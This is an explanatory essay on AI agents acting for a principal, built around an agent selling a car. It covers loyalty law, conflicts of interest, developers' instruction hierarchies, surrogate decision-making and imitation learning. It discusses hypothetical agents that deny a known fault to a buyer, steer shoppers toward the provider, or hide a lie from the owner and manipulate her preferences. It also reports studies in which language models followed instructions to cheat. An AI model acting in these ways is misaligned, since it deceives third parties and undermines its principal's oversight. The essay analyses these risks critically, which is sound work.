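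Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss Amazon's shopping agents. "Buy for Me", which Amazon introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a person's shopping history to recommend products. The company has an incentive to keep shoppers in its app, collect data on what they buy from competitors and steer them towards its advertisers, and it doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. This is evidence that Amazon has a conflict of interest, but not that it steers shoppers. Human agents, however, have to disclose conflicts before any harm is done, because a client can seldom prove afterwards that a conflict affected the advice.

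The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and would forbid them to let it steer users towards the companies' own products in ways that materially harm those users. Companies could use the data the agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would need the user's approval before taking certain high-stakes actions. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would similarly forbid conduct that benefits the agent to the user's detriment.

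A provider might reply that somebody has to pay for the agent, and that human agents earn commissions too. The law allows an agent to profit from a deal if the principal consents, so a provider that openly takes two per cent from sellers, with its users' consent, need not be disloyal. Genasci Smith and colleagues respond that disclosure helps only people with the time and skill to evaluate it, and that a user can't judge options the agent never showed her. Their response is strong when the disclosure is buried in the terms of service, but weaker when the agent tells the user, at the moment of purchase, that a cheaper offer exists and that its provider earns nothing from it.

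They admit that enforcement would be difficult in either case. A user who can't see that she overpaid by $25 won't sue, and suing would hardly be worth it anyway. They also want Congress to start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist, so the woman selling her car would not be covered at first.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) reports similar recommendations by Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow there. She also worries that a disloyal agent could not only pick the wrong shop but also help the shop charge the user more, because the agent may know better than any seller how much the user is willing to pay.

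### Developers' rules on whom to obey

AI developers have written rules about whose instructions their models should follow first. Riedl and Desai describe the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Specification of February 2025, which put the platform's instructions first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's revision of December 2025 still ranked developers above users. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, likewise gives operators, the businesses that deploy its model, more trust by default than it gives users. Operators may limit what the model does for users, but they may not direct it to work against users' basic interests, for instance by deceiving them in ways that harm them.

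Whether such a ranking is disloyal depends on whose agent the model is. In an example Riedl and Desai take from OpenAI's document, a seller's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to say more about the seller's own. That is fine because the assistant represents the seller. If a shopper's own agent followed the same instruction, it would work against her. A general ranking of businesses above users doesn't distinguish these cases. A rule like Anthropic's handles deception better, but it leaves open whether paying $25 too much harms a user's basic interests, while under agency law the amount wouldn't matter.

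Riedl and Desai also consider an agent that passes over the cheapest record player because another vendor is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the developer trained into the agent. They regard this as a failure of loyalty too. Their view is hard to dispute if the agent doesn't tell the user its reason, since she is paying for somebody else's cause. If it told her about both vendors, she could decide for herself whether the cause was worth the difference in price.

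### Three ways to be misaligned

The philosopher LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sorts these failures by three axes along which an AI system can be misaligned. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates a task to an agent whose incentives or information differ from her own.

The *objectives* axis concerns the gap between the goal a system pursues and the goal people have. The owner typed a price and a date, but she also doesn't want the buyer to come back angry next month. The *information* axis concerns what the principal can see and check. If the owner never reads the agent's emails, she won't know that it lied. The *principals* axis concerns whose goals the system serves when people want different things from it.

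LaCroix separates the axes because a system can improve on one without improving on another. The shopping agent that pays $450 may pursue its provider's goal exactly, and the provider may be able to inspect every step. The agent would then be well aligned with the provider but still badly aligned with the shopper. LaCroix therefore holds that a system can be aligned only relative to somebody, and that institutions, not engineers alone, have to decide whose interests count.

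His use of "principal" fits surrogates badly because it includes everyone who builds, runs or uses a system, whom he calls shareholders, and everyone it affects, whom he calls stakeholders. By that definition, the car buyer is a principal of the seller's agent. An agent that owed loyalty to both would have the conflict of interest that agency law forbids. It is better to say that the buyer has claims against the agent, including a claim to honesty, and that these limit what it may do for the seller but don't entitle the buyer to its services.

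### What a role permits

A strict duty of loyalty would deal with the provider's claim by excluding it. It might leave the buyer worse off, because an agent with no divided loyalties has every reason to keep quiet about the gearbox. The classic defence of such conduct appeals to the agent's role. A defence lawyer whose client has privately confessed says nothing about it in court, and most people think she is right, although they would think badly of a neighbour who shielded a criminal in the same way. The legal philosopher David Luban examined arguments of this kind critically in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). One version runs as follows:

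1. The institution to which the role belongs, such as the criminal trial, is a good one.
2. The institution needs people who act for one side only.
3. Acting for one side sometimes requires conduct that would be wrong outside the role.
4. If a good institution requires some conduct of a person in a role, she may engage in it.
5. Therefore, a person in such a role may do some things that would otherwise be wrong.

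The first premise is plausible for trials, which have a judge and a lawyer on each side, and for markets when the parties bargain over price, since a buyer can look up what similar cars cost. It is much weaker for hidden faults. The economist George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 paper on used cars, which Kolt cites. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for an average car, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average gets worse. An agent that hides the gearbox fault therefore damages the market that is supposed to excuse its conduct.

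The second premise also holds better for trials than for sales. Most defendants can't conduct their own defence, whereas people sell cars every day without an agent. Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to want one-sided agents in markets: the alternative may be a platform that serves itself. But they have in mind a market where each party has a representative, so their reason doesn't apply when the owner has an agent that can write persuasive emails all night and the buyer has nobody.

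As for the third premise, loyalty does require the agent to keep some secrets. It shouldn't tell the buyer that the owner would accept £4,000. The mechanic's report is confidential too, so the agent may not simply forward it. But if the buyer asks about faults, the agent can keep the secret without lying, by saying that it can't comment on the car's condition and suggesting an inspection. The buyer might become suspicious and offer less, which would cost the owner money, but a principal isn't entitled under agency law to the proceeds of deceit. Silence could also deceive the buyer if the agent has already advertised the car as being in excellent condition, because it would leave that false statement uncorrected.

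The fourth premise lets a role create permissions that nobody had before, but a surrogate does not need a premise that strong. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) say that a delegate exercises an entitlement the principal already has, rather than claiming a new one. This fits even the defence lawyer fairly well, since she is allowed to keep quiet about the confession partly because the accused has a right to silence. By the same test, the car agent may keep quiet only where the owner could. English law, for instance, generally lets a private seller stay silent about a fault but not misdescribe the car, so the same limits apply to the agent.

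However, the owner can break her silence whenever her conscience troubles her, while a loyal agent has a duty to stay silent because the secret isn't its own. An agent that treats this duty as settled from the start may keep a secret that the owner would have been willing to give up. She may have forgotten that the report was in her inbox. The agent also has a duty to tell its principal what she would want to know, so it can tell her that a buyer has asked about faults and that it has found the mechanic's report, and ask her what to say.

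The role argument therefore doesn't excuse a lie about the gearbox. It lets the agent stay silent only as far as the owner herself could, and at most when one owner is selling one car. Johanna Thoma asks whose proxy an agent is, and part of that question is whether the agent's silence is the owner's choice or the provider's policy.

### Knowing that one is dealing with an agent

The buyer can't take any of this into account unless he knows an agent is writing to him. Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem, and note that computer scientists have mostly studied how an agent relates to its user rather than to third parties. They mention bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. The restaurant loses money if nobody turns up, and it can't tell these bots from an agent that represents a regular customer. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that an agent now typically presents its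 user's credentials, so a bank or merchant sees only the user. They want agents to carry credentials showing who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the agent may do.

Sometimes the third party is a business that would rather not deal with agents at all. Websites have long blocked bots, and many now ban AI agents too. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company, over its agent's access to Amazon's site. Pattison and colleagues report that the standard emerging in that case would require an agent to have authorisation from both the platform and the user. They argue instead for a strong presumption that someone entitled to use a service may use it through an authorised agent. In their view, agents should identify themselves in return, and platforms could restrict them to prevent concrete harms, using the least restrictive means available.

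This proposal seems right for the owner's listing, since she could post it and answer enquiries herself, and the website loses little if a program does it for her. It is less clearly right when the website's rules were written for people acting at human speed. An agent that sends a thousand opening offers in a minute does something its principal could not do herself, even if she was entitled to. Pattison and colleagues allow for this by noting that agents can be limited to what their principals could do and are entitled to do.

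### Moral, legal and user demands

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that philosophers have discovered the one true moral theory and that engineers have built it into every AI agent. The Jones family sends its agent to do the weekly shopping, but it never comes back because it has gone to dig wells and distribute medicine. Under the theory, an agent with no moral standing of its own must help those in greatest need before it runs errands for well-off people.

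Baum uses the story to distinguish moral disagreement from conflict between different kinds of demand. Everyone in the story agrees about morality, yet the Joneses still have no groceries. An agent faces moral demands, legal demands and demands from its user, and meeting one set doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Someone might object that the Joneses have no complaint if the theory is true, but Baum's point doesn't depend on whether moral demands override the others, a question he leaves open. An agent that always did what was morally best would not be a surrogate, because it would not be pursuing its principal's interests.

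Staying silent about the gearbox is a more ordinary conflict of this kind. The owner wants her £4,000, and the law may let her say nothing, but many people would think that a decent seller mentions a fault that will leave the buyer with a large repair bill. A false denial is an easier case, because it is both illegal and immoral, and the only reason for it is the user's goal.

The user may also have delegated the task in a way that avoids facing the conflict. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a program explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set the program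 a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest.

In further studies, participants wrote instructions in plain language for human agents and for language models. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often than they asked the human agents. But the models were much more likely than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat outright. Explicit warnings to the models reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

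The stakes in a die-roll game are small and no buyer ends up with a broken gearbox, so the percentages can't be expected to be the same in a car sale. The difference between the ways of instructing the agent is more informative. If the owner sets only a goal, such as "at least £4,000 by the end of the month", she can profit from a lie without having to ask for it. If the agent asks her whether to mention the gearbox, she has to tell it whether to lie, and the experiments suggest that many people who would be willing to leave the matter vague would balk at telling it to lie.

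### Agents that follow the law

One could also build the limit into the agent. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents that are loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law and refuse illegal instructions. They are most concerned with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of the law such as constitutional and criminal law. They argue that engineers need not translate statutes into code, since current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Riedl and Desai similarly conclude that shopping agents should be loyal except where loyalty would break the law.

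Opponents can object that such an agent works for its user but also checks her instructions on behalf of the state, and she can't stop it from doing so. Kapoor and colleagues raise the related worry that the techniques that make models refuse harmful requests could also let a platform enforce its own rules on users before they act, whether or not those rules are legitimate. A government could use the same techniques to enforce bad laws.

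A defender can answer that human agents are already in this position, because agency law requires them to follow only lawful instructions. But a human agent can decide that a law is unjust, help her client break it and accept the risk of punishment. Software built to refuse prevents that decision, and does so for every user at once. The objection is strong against agents that enforce every regulation, but much weaker against agents that enforce only the core prohibitions O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise. In government, the design would also protect citizens from the state, because an official who wants to do something illegal currently needs people willing to help, and obedient software could replace them.

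The agent can refuse to write the false email and still be its owner's surrogate, because she can write it herself and answer for it. If it then reports her to the authorities, it is no longer acting as her surrogate, because it has used her confidential information against her. She would be foolish to give it access to her inbox again.

A law-following agent would not deny the fault if the buyer asked about it. But where the law lets a private seller keep quiet, the agent could say nothing to a buyer who didn't ask.

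## What the agent's behaviour should match

The car agent may still have to make choices that law and loyalty don't settle, such as whether to mention the gearbox to a buyer who hasn't asked, how long to haggle, and whom to invite for a viewing. What the owner would do is only a rough guide to these choices, because she doesn't always do what she thinks is right and can't do everything the agent can.

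### Comparing two policies

Computer scientists usually treat this problem as part of *value alignment*, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on the subject and found that definitions varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Behavioural matching is a narrower aim and can be defined precisely.

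The definition starts from a *policy*, which Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe as what defines an agent's way of behaving at a given time. More fully, a policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each situation. The owner has a policy too, though she has never written it down. Let P(a|s) be the probability that she takes action a in situation s, and A(a|s) the probability that the agent does. Their disagreement in that situation is

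d(s) = ½ Σₐ |P(a|s) − A(a|s)|

This is 0 if they take each action equally often, and 1 if they never take the same one. The mismatch over all the situations the agent will meet is

M = Σₛ f(s) · w(s) · d(s)

where f(s) is the fraction of cases in which situation s comes up, and w(s) is how much a disagreement there matters. Statisticians have other ways to measure disagreement, but any of them would require the same three choices: which of the owner's policies to use as P, which situations to count, and how to weight them.

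Suppose that when buyers ask the owner about faults in something she is selling, she lies in three conversations out of ten. An agent that always tells the truth has a disagreement of 0.3 with her. An agent that also lies in three out of ten has a disagreement of 0, but it may not lie in the same conversations as she would. If the two lie independently of each other, both tell the truth in 49 per cent of conversations and both lie in 9 per cent, so they agree only 58 per cent of the time. The truthful agent agrees with her 70 per cent of the time. A designer who wants the agent to lie as often as the owner does would therefore build a different agent from a designer who wants it to match her answers as often as possible.

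The conflict disappears if the designer describes the situations more finely. Perhaps the owner lies only when her rent is overdue. "A buyer asks about faults" then covers two situations, and she is entirely predictable in each, so an agent that knows about the rent can agree with her every time. Choosing the situations also means choosing how often each one comes up. The agent's work won't resemble the owner's past sales, because the agent may hear from thirty buyers in an hour, some of them using agents of their own. She has never been in that position, so there is no record of how she behaves in it.

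The weights can reverse a comparison between two agents. In a hundred enquiries, one agent might depart from the owner's choices only in the five about faults, where it lies and she would not. Another might depart from them in ten, but only by offering viewings on a different day. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, the lying agent has a mismatch of 0.05 and looks better than the other, at 0.10. If disagreements about faults have a weight of 50, the lying agent's mismatch rises to 2.5. Somebody has to choose that weight, and the buyer might well choose a higher one than the owner. The formula also gives the same mismatch to an agent that lies where she would be honest and one that is honest where she would lie. Anyone who thinks the first is worse has to give the two kinds of disagreement different weights.

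### Six possible targets

The hardest of the three choices is which policy to use as P. Gabriel and Ghazavi find three prominent answers among AI researchers: aligning systems with a person's instructions, intentions or preferences. Gabriel, a philosopher, had listed six targets in 2020.

The car sale can show how they differ if we add some details about the owner. She tends to lie when she is short of money and a buyer is waiting, and she regrets it afterwards. Last winter she falsely told a buyer that her washing machine had never leaked, felt bad about it for weeks and sent him £50. Now her rent is overdue, and a buyer has asked the agent whether anything is wrong with the car.

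1. *Instructions.* The agent does what she told it to do. She asked for at least £4,000 by the end of the month and told it to answer enquiries. A denial satisfies every word of this, and so does the truth if the buyer still pays.
2. *Expressed intentions.* The agent does what she meant. She meant an ordinary sale that wouldn't cause trouble later, so the agent shouldn't take her silence about faults as permission to lie. But she never thought about this question, so no intention of hers answers it, and the agent should ask her.
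3. *Revealed preferences.* The agent does what her behaviour shows she prefers. When money is short, she lies, so the agent denies the fault.
4. *Ideal preferences.* The agent does what she would want if she were informed and reasoning well. She would then remember the washing machine and foresee the buyer's anger. The agent admits the fault and offers a lower price.
5. *Interests.* The agent does what is good for her. If she needs the car to get to work, the agent might advise her not to sell it at all, and look for help with the rent.
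6. *Values.* The agent does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it. If she believes in answering honestly when asked, it admits the fault. If her society expects sellers to volunteer such things, the agent should have put the gearbox in the advertisement.

These targets call for a denial, a question to the owner, a lower price, a different advertisement and no sale. An agent can't match all of them, and a developer who promises an agent that "does what you want" hasn't said which target it will match.

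Revealed preferences are attractive because they rely on evidence that the agent can observe. However, an owner who cares more about £4,000 than about honesty and an owner who cares about honesty but panics could tell the same lies, even though only one of them sent the £50. An agent could count the payment as behaviour too, but it would then have to decide whether the lie or the payment better reflected the owner's preferences, and it can't decide that from her conduct alone.

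Matching the owner's ideal preferences would mean overriding what she wants in a panic, which seems right for this owner. It wouldn't help with an owner who lies calmly and never regrets it, because better information might only teach her which buyers are unlikely to sue. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out more generally that a person's instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Matching the owner's interests wouldn't reliably rule out the lie either, since £4,000 might do her a lot of good if nobody found out. Of the six, only values can rule out the lie for every owner, and only if they include society's values as well as the owner's.

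### Deciding for patients

Doctors and judges have faced a similar choice for much longer. When a patient can't make a medical decision, someone else, also called a surrogate, has to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the two legal standards that guide surrogates. *Substituted judgement* requires the surrogate to work out what this patient would have wanted in the circumstances if able to decide, and rests on respect for autonomy. *Best interests* requires the surrogate to choose what would be good for the patient, and rests on beneficence, the duty to do people good.

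According to the encyclopedia, the usual legal view is that a surrogate should first follow any instructions the patient left, then use substituted judgement, and turn to best interests only if too little is known about the patient's wishes and values. In Gabriel's terms, this roughly puts instructions first, preferences second and interests last.

The standards diverge because people don't always choose what is good for them, and because what is good for them can change. The encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and doesn't want doctors to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music. Her earlier wishes count against prolonging her life, but her current interests seem to favour it.

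English law treats a patient's wishes as evidence of his best interests, but other evidence can outweigh them. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley* explains that the Mental Capacity Act of 2005 makes anyone assessing best interests consider the patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so a strict choice between best interests and substituted judgement is a false dichotomy. The two standards can still conflict, and a judge quoted in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* held that the decision must rest on the patient's best interests and not on what he would have decided. Defining best interests as nothing more than a person's preferences would remove the conflict, but *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* warns that the standard would then collapse into substituted judgement.

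Substituted judgement is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for the car owner. On the common reading, the surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, describe a man who loves his family but becomes angry under the stress of medical decisions and ignores their interests. He always regrets it and apologises. If he is unconscious, a surrogate who decides as he would have must ignore their interests too. Phillips and Wendler see very little value in continuing this pattern on his behalf. They propose that surrogates instead promote the life the patient valued for himself, which they call the *endorsed life*.

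Their proposal also explains why a record of past choices isn't enough. In another of their examples, a patient who has always avoided injections needs intravenous antibiotics. If she avoided them because her religion forbids invasive procedures, the surrogate should refuse the treatment. If she avoided them out of a fear that she thought baseless and wished she could overcome, the surrogate should accept it. Her past behaviour would be the same in both cases, so an agent that had learned only from that behaviour would make the same decision in both.

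By this reasoning, the car agent shouldn't lie for its owner, because her regret shows that lying isn't part of the life she values. The endorsed life also affects the weights in the formula. Phillips and Wendler point out that a person's values often don't favour any one option, and that a patient gains nothing from a prediction of which pair of socks he would arbitrarily have picked. If the owner doesn't care whether the viewing is on Tuesday or Thursday, a disagreement about the day should have a weight of zero.

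The car owner, however, is conscious and can tell the agent what she wants. Phillips and Wendler separate respect for a person's values from respect for her *liberty*, which means not interfering with a competent adult's choices even when they are unwise or conflict with her own values. An unconscious patient who left no instructions has made no choice for a surrogate to respect, so the surrogate can be guided only by his values. If the owner tells the agent to take £3,000 today because she is tired of dealing with it, the agent may warn her that she'll regret it, but it should take the money. Overruling her in the name of the life she endorses would treat her as if she were unable to choose.

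But her liberty covers her own affairs and doesn't extend to deceiving the buyer. Medicine is a less useful guide to how the agent should treat other people. A patient's treatment can deeply affect his family, and the endorsed life includes their interests as far as he cared about them, but it doesn't protect strangers he cared nothing about.

### Reasoning as the principal

Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers, have aimed to match the agent's behaviour to the principal's own conduct. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) let the user choose which of four moral theories a machine reasons with: utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism or a Christian divine command theory. The user can adjust the chosen theory within limits, and the result is a small file listing the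 principles she accepts and the kinds of beings whose welfare counts.

The file also names the person, family or business the machine reasons for. Rautenbach and Keet deliberately don't allow the machine to be named there, since it is unclear whether a machine could be blamed for anything. Instead, it reasons with the person as the actor. They say that its action should then be identical to the person's, and that the person can therefore carry the moral responsibility for it. If this worked, it would close the responsibility gap without anyone having to decide whether machines are moral agents.

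Rautenbach and Keet take one of their test cases from Jason Millar. Mia is an alcoholic who can't look after herself because of an injury. She is very drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. Suppose her file lists her as an egoist and gives no weight to requests she makes when she is more than 30 per cent drunk. The robot estimates she is 85 per cent drunk, so it has no duty to obey. Another drink would harm her body, and physical well-being is a good under her theory, so the robot refuses. If her file lists her as a Kantian, the robot serves the drink. Rautenbach and Keet reason that refusing would use her as a mere means to the robot's goal of healing her.

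The egoist robot doesn't do what Mia would do, since she would pour the drink herself if she could reach the bottle. Its action matches her theory once her present state is discounted, which makes it much closer to her ideal preferences than to her conduct. The discount seems sensible, but it makes the paper's own example inconsistent with the claim that the agent's action and the user's should be identical. The paper includes a similar setting for external pressures such as bereavement. A designer could extend it to overdue rent, and the car agent would then give less weight to an instruction to lie if the owner sent it in a panic.

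Identical actions wouldn't be enough to make the principal responsible either. If my neighbour cuts down a tree that I was about to cut down myself, he is still the one responsible. The car owner is responsible for the agent's messages because of how she set up the agent, even if she would never have written some of them herself. If the agent acts much as she would have, she can't excuse herself by saying that it acted out of character, but the conditions about control and foresight still apply.

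Matching can also reproduce a principal's wrongdoing. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects domestic abuse. It may call the police if it reasons for the family, but decide to protect the abusive husband by not calling if it reasons for him. They acknowledge that reasoning for one person puts that person's interests ahead of other people's. They evaluated their design by working through three dilemmas under the four theories, and found that different theories led to different actions. They didn't compare the results with any real person's decisions, so they intended the agent to choose the same action as its principal but didn't show that it does.

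### When the agent can do more than its principal

Even an honest owner might not want an agent that does what she would do. She is at work all day and dislikes haggling, so she would accept the first offer of £4,000. The agent can write to thirty buyers in a minute, look up what every similar car has sold for, and bargain all night. She uses it to get a higher price than she would get herself. But because she never writes to thirty buyers in a minute, that action has a probability of zero under P, and the formula counts the agent's speed as a mismatch.

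A defender of matching might reply that the agent should do what she would do if she had its abilities. Phillips and Wendler report an objection that critics of substituted judgement have made to a similar move. A surrogate deciding for a relative who has had a stroke must imagine what the relative would choose if she were competent. But if she were competent, she presumably wouldn't have had the stroke, and a healthy woman wouldn't choose to take medicine for one. Imagining her as competent removes the reason a decision was needed. Similarly, an owner who could bargain all night with thirty people and remember every email she had ever received would hardly need an agent. She might also treat buyers differently, since people don't always behave as they did before once they can easily get the better of others, and nobody has evidence about how this particular woman would use such abilities.

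The owner can also do things that the agent can't, or that she wouldn't want it to do for her. She has driven the car for years and can honestly tell a buyer that it starts well in winter, while the agent knows only what is in her emails. Some decisions are also valuable to her partly because she makes them herself. She might let a young nurse have the car for £3,500 because she liked her, but she probably wouldn't want the agent to take £500 off the price on her behalf, even if it had correctly predicted that she would.

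Critics of substituted judgement in medicine imagine a patient who would have chosen to turn off his own ventilator. He might still want his daughter, as his surrogate, to keep him on it, because turning it off could leave her feeling that she had killed him. An AI agent wouldn't feel that guilt, but the example shows that what a person would do can differ from what he would want his surrogate to do for him, even when everyone agrees about his values.

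The argument from different abilities succeeds as an objection to the agent copying its owner's conduct. It has little force in routine matters where the agent has no relevant advantage, such as which evenings suit the owner for a viewing. It matters most where the agent is much faster or better informed than the owner, which is also where she gains most from using it.

### Matching approval

One reply is that the agent should make the choices its owner would approve of, given what it knows and can do. The designer replaces P with a policy that gives those choices. Writing to thirty buyers then counts as a match, and giving the nurse a discount without asking counts as a mismatch. This standard also allows for the agent's uncertainty. If the agent is only fairly sure that the owner would accept £3,900, she would approve of it checking with her first, even though she would never need to check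 when acting for herself.

But she may approve of different things at different times. On the day her rent is due, she might be relieved to hear that the agent has denied the fault and sold the car. A week later, she might wish it hadn't. Using her considered view corrects for panic, but some changes of mind have nothing to do with clearer thinking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's informed preferences can drift, or change because they deliberately take up a new way of life. The later preferences needn't be any more rational than the earlier ones. Phillips and Wendler would have the surrogate use the values a person most recently held while competent. This works well if she changed them freely, but less well if she has stopped minding lies because three years of debt have worn her down.

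Medical preferences show that this difficulty isn't rare. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research showing that people often change their minds about life-sustaining treatment, and are more likely to do so if they have no advance directive. People without a directive are also the most likely to need substituted judgement. Likewise, an owner who never told her agent what to say about faults may have no settled view for it to match.

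An agent that aims for its owner's approval also has an incentive to influence it. The agent could report the sale and leave out the lie, or persuade her that all sellers do this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly worry that systems that optimise for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences. A designer can specify that only informed approval counts, but then the agent must judge how much to tell her, and she can't easily check what it left out. An owner who lies without regret would approve of the lie however much the agent told her.

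### Matching the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system that serves one person should ultimately aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than match that person's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price, but they object to it for systems that help someone across many parts of her life over a long time.

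A good assistant, as they describe it, isn't overconfident about what its user wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When a choice is so hard that neither option seems better, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It understands the values behind the user's requests and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse if the user asked it to harm somebody directly.

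An agent built to this ideal wouldn't infer from the washing machine that the owner wants to deceive the car buyer. It would ask her the buyer's question and refuse to write a denial. It would still have to learn how she weighs a quick sale against a high price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that assistants must learn each user's preferences, but they treat this as separate from learning how to assist someone in light of those preferences. They add that developers already train models towards such standards to some extent, because raters usually judge whether a model's replies are helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they would want those replies for themselves.

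A standard for agents can take account of their extra abilities, such as speed, and it doesn't depend on what a tired woman with overdue rent would type in a panic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate the standard, but at present the provider writes most of the rules its agents follow. A provider could describe a good assistant as one that keeps its users shopping. The law of agency is a better starting point, because no single company wrote it.

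The ideal is also vague about the cases that people dispute. Respect for other people rules out the false denial, but it's unclear whether it requires the agent to mention the gearbox to a buyer who never asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to give a definitive list of criteria, which they think society has to decide. If the standard left the matter open, the agent would have to return to the owner's considered wishes or ask her.

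The two replies work better together, with the role determining which actions are open to the agent and the agent choosing among them by what its owner would approve of. The role permits almost any choice of price, timing and buyer, so the agent should match the owner closely on these. When a buyer asks about faults, the role permits only an honest answer or an open refusal to comment, so the agent will behave differently from an owner who would have lied. If the owner lies in three such conversations out of ten and the agent never does, their disagreement is 0.3, and training the agent to reduce that number to zero would teach it to lie.

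## Learning a person's behaviour or goals from observation

Even where the agent should match its owner closely, someone has to find out what she would choose or approve of, and she won't write it all down. Much of the research has therefore started from watching people, with a machine either copying what a person does or inferring her goals from her behaviour. Both approaches have problems that asking her can partly solve.

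### Copying what she does

*Imitation learning* trains a machine to act as a particular person acts. Researchers call that person the expert, so the car owner is the expert here even if she is bad at selling cars. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, has two steps. A developer first records pairs of situations and actions, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. A situation might be a buyer's message together with the emails before it, and the action is the reply the owner sent. The developer then fits a policy to these pairs, adjusting the numbers inside a model until it gives the recorded actions the highest possible probability. With A(a|s) again standing for the agent's policy, this means minimising

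L = −Σᵢ log A(aᵢ|sᵢ)

A recorded reply adds almost nothing to L if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if the probability was near 0. The procedure doesn't involve a goal, so the agent may learn that the owner politely refuses offers of £3,800 without learning why.

Fitting a policy in this way assumes that the agent will meet the same kinds of situation as the expert did. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out that this is false, because the agent's own actions influence which situation comes next. Suppose the agent invites a buyer to a viewing on a Sunday, when the owner is always away. The buyer finds nobody at home and sends an angry message. The owner never misses a viewing, so her records contain no angry buyers. The agent therefore has no example to copy and will probably reply badly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation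 Learning* (2020) uses the name *covariate shift* for this difference between the situations in training and those the agent's actions lead to.

Ross and Bagnell showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. To see why, suppose a task has T steps, and that in familiar situations the agent has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, meaning a choice the owner would not have made. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is then at most ε. In the worst case, that mistake puts the agent in unfamiliar territory and it gets every later step wrong too, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes in all. Adding up the possibilities for the first mistake gives

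expected mistakes ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

An agent that recovers after each mistake makes only εT on average.

Over 20 messages with a 1 per cent error rate, the agent that recovers makes 0.2 mistakes on average, while the agent that never recovers makes about 2.0 (the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the 20 steps). Over 40 messages, the averages are 0.4 and about 7.2. The agent that never recovers still completes 82 per cent of 20-message conversations without a mistake, but it averages about eleven mistakes in each of the other 18 per cent. An owner who checked a handful of conversations might well see nothing wrong.

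The harm from an agent's mistake depends on whether other people help correct it. A buyer who is given an impossible time for a viewing will usually say so. But if the agent accepts £400 because it misread £4,000, the buyer has good reason to keep quiet.

### Asking her about the agent's own situations

One remedy is to collect the owner's answers in the situations that the agent actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For the car agent it would work like this:

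1. Fit a policy to the owner's past emails.
2. Let the agent handle some conversations, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the owner what she would have done in each one.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, fit a new policy, and go back to step 2.

The owner can also take some of the turns herself. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the mixed policy as βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, where π* is the expert's policy, π̂ is the agent's, and β is the expert's share. After a few rounds, the data include conversations with angry buyers and what the owner would write to them. If she could still rescue such a conversation, the agent can learn to do so too, and its mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

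Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering a car in a racing game, with a human expert, and on playing Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the right moves. It outperformed earlier methods on both. A crash in a racing game does no harm, but the car-selling agent would make its early mistakes with real buyers unless the developer could simulate buyers. The owner would also have to answer many questions about conversations she hoped to avoid by using an agent.

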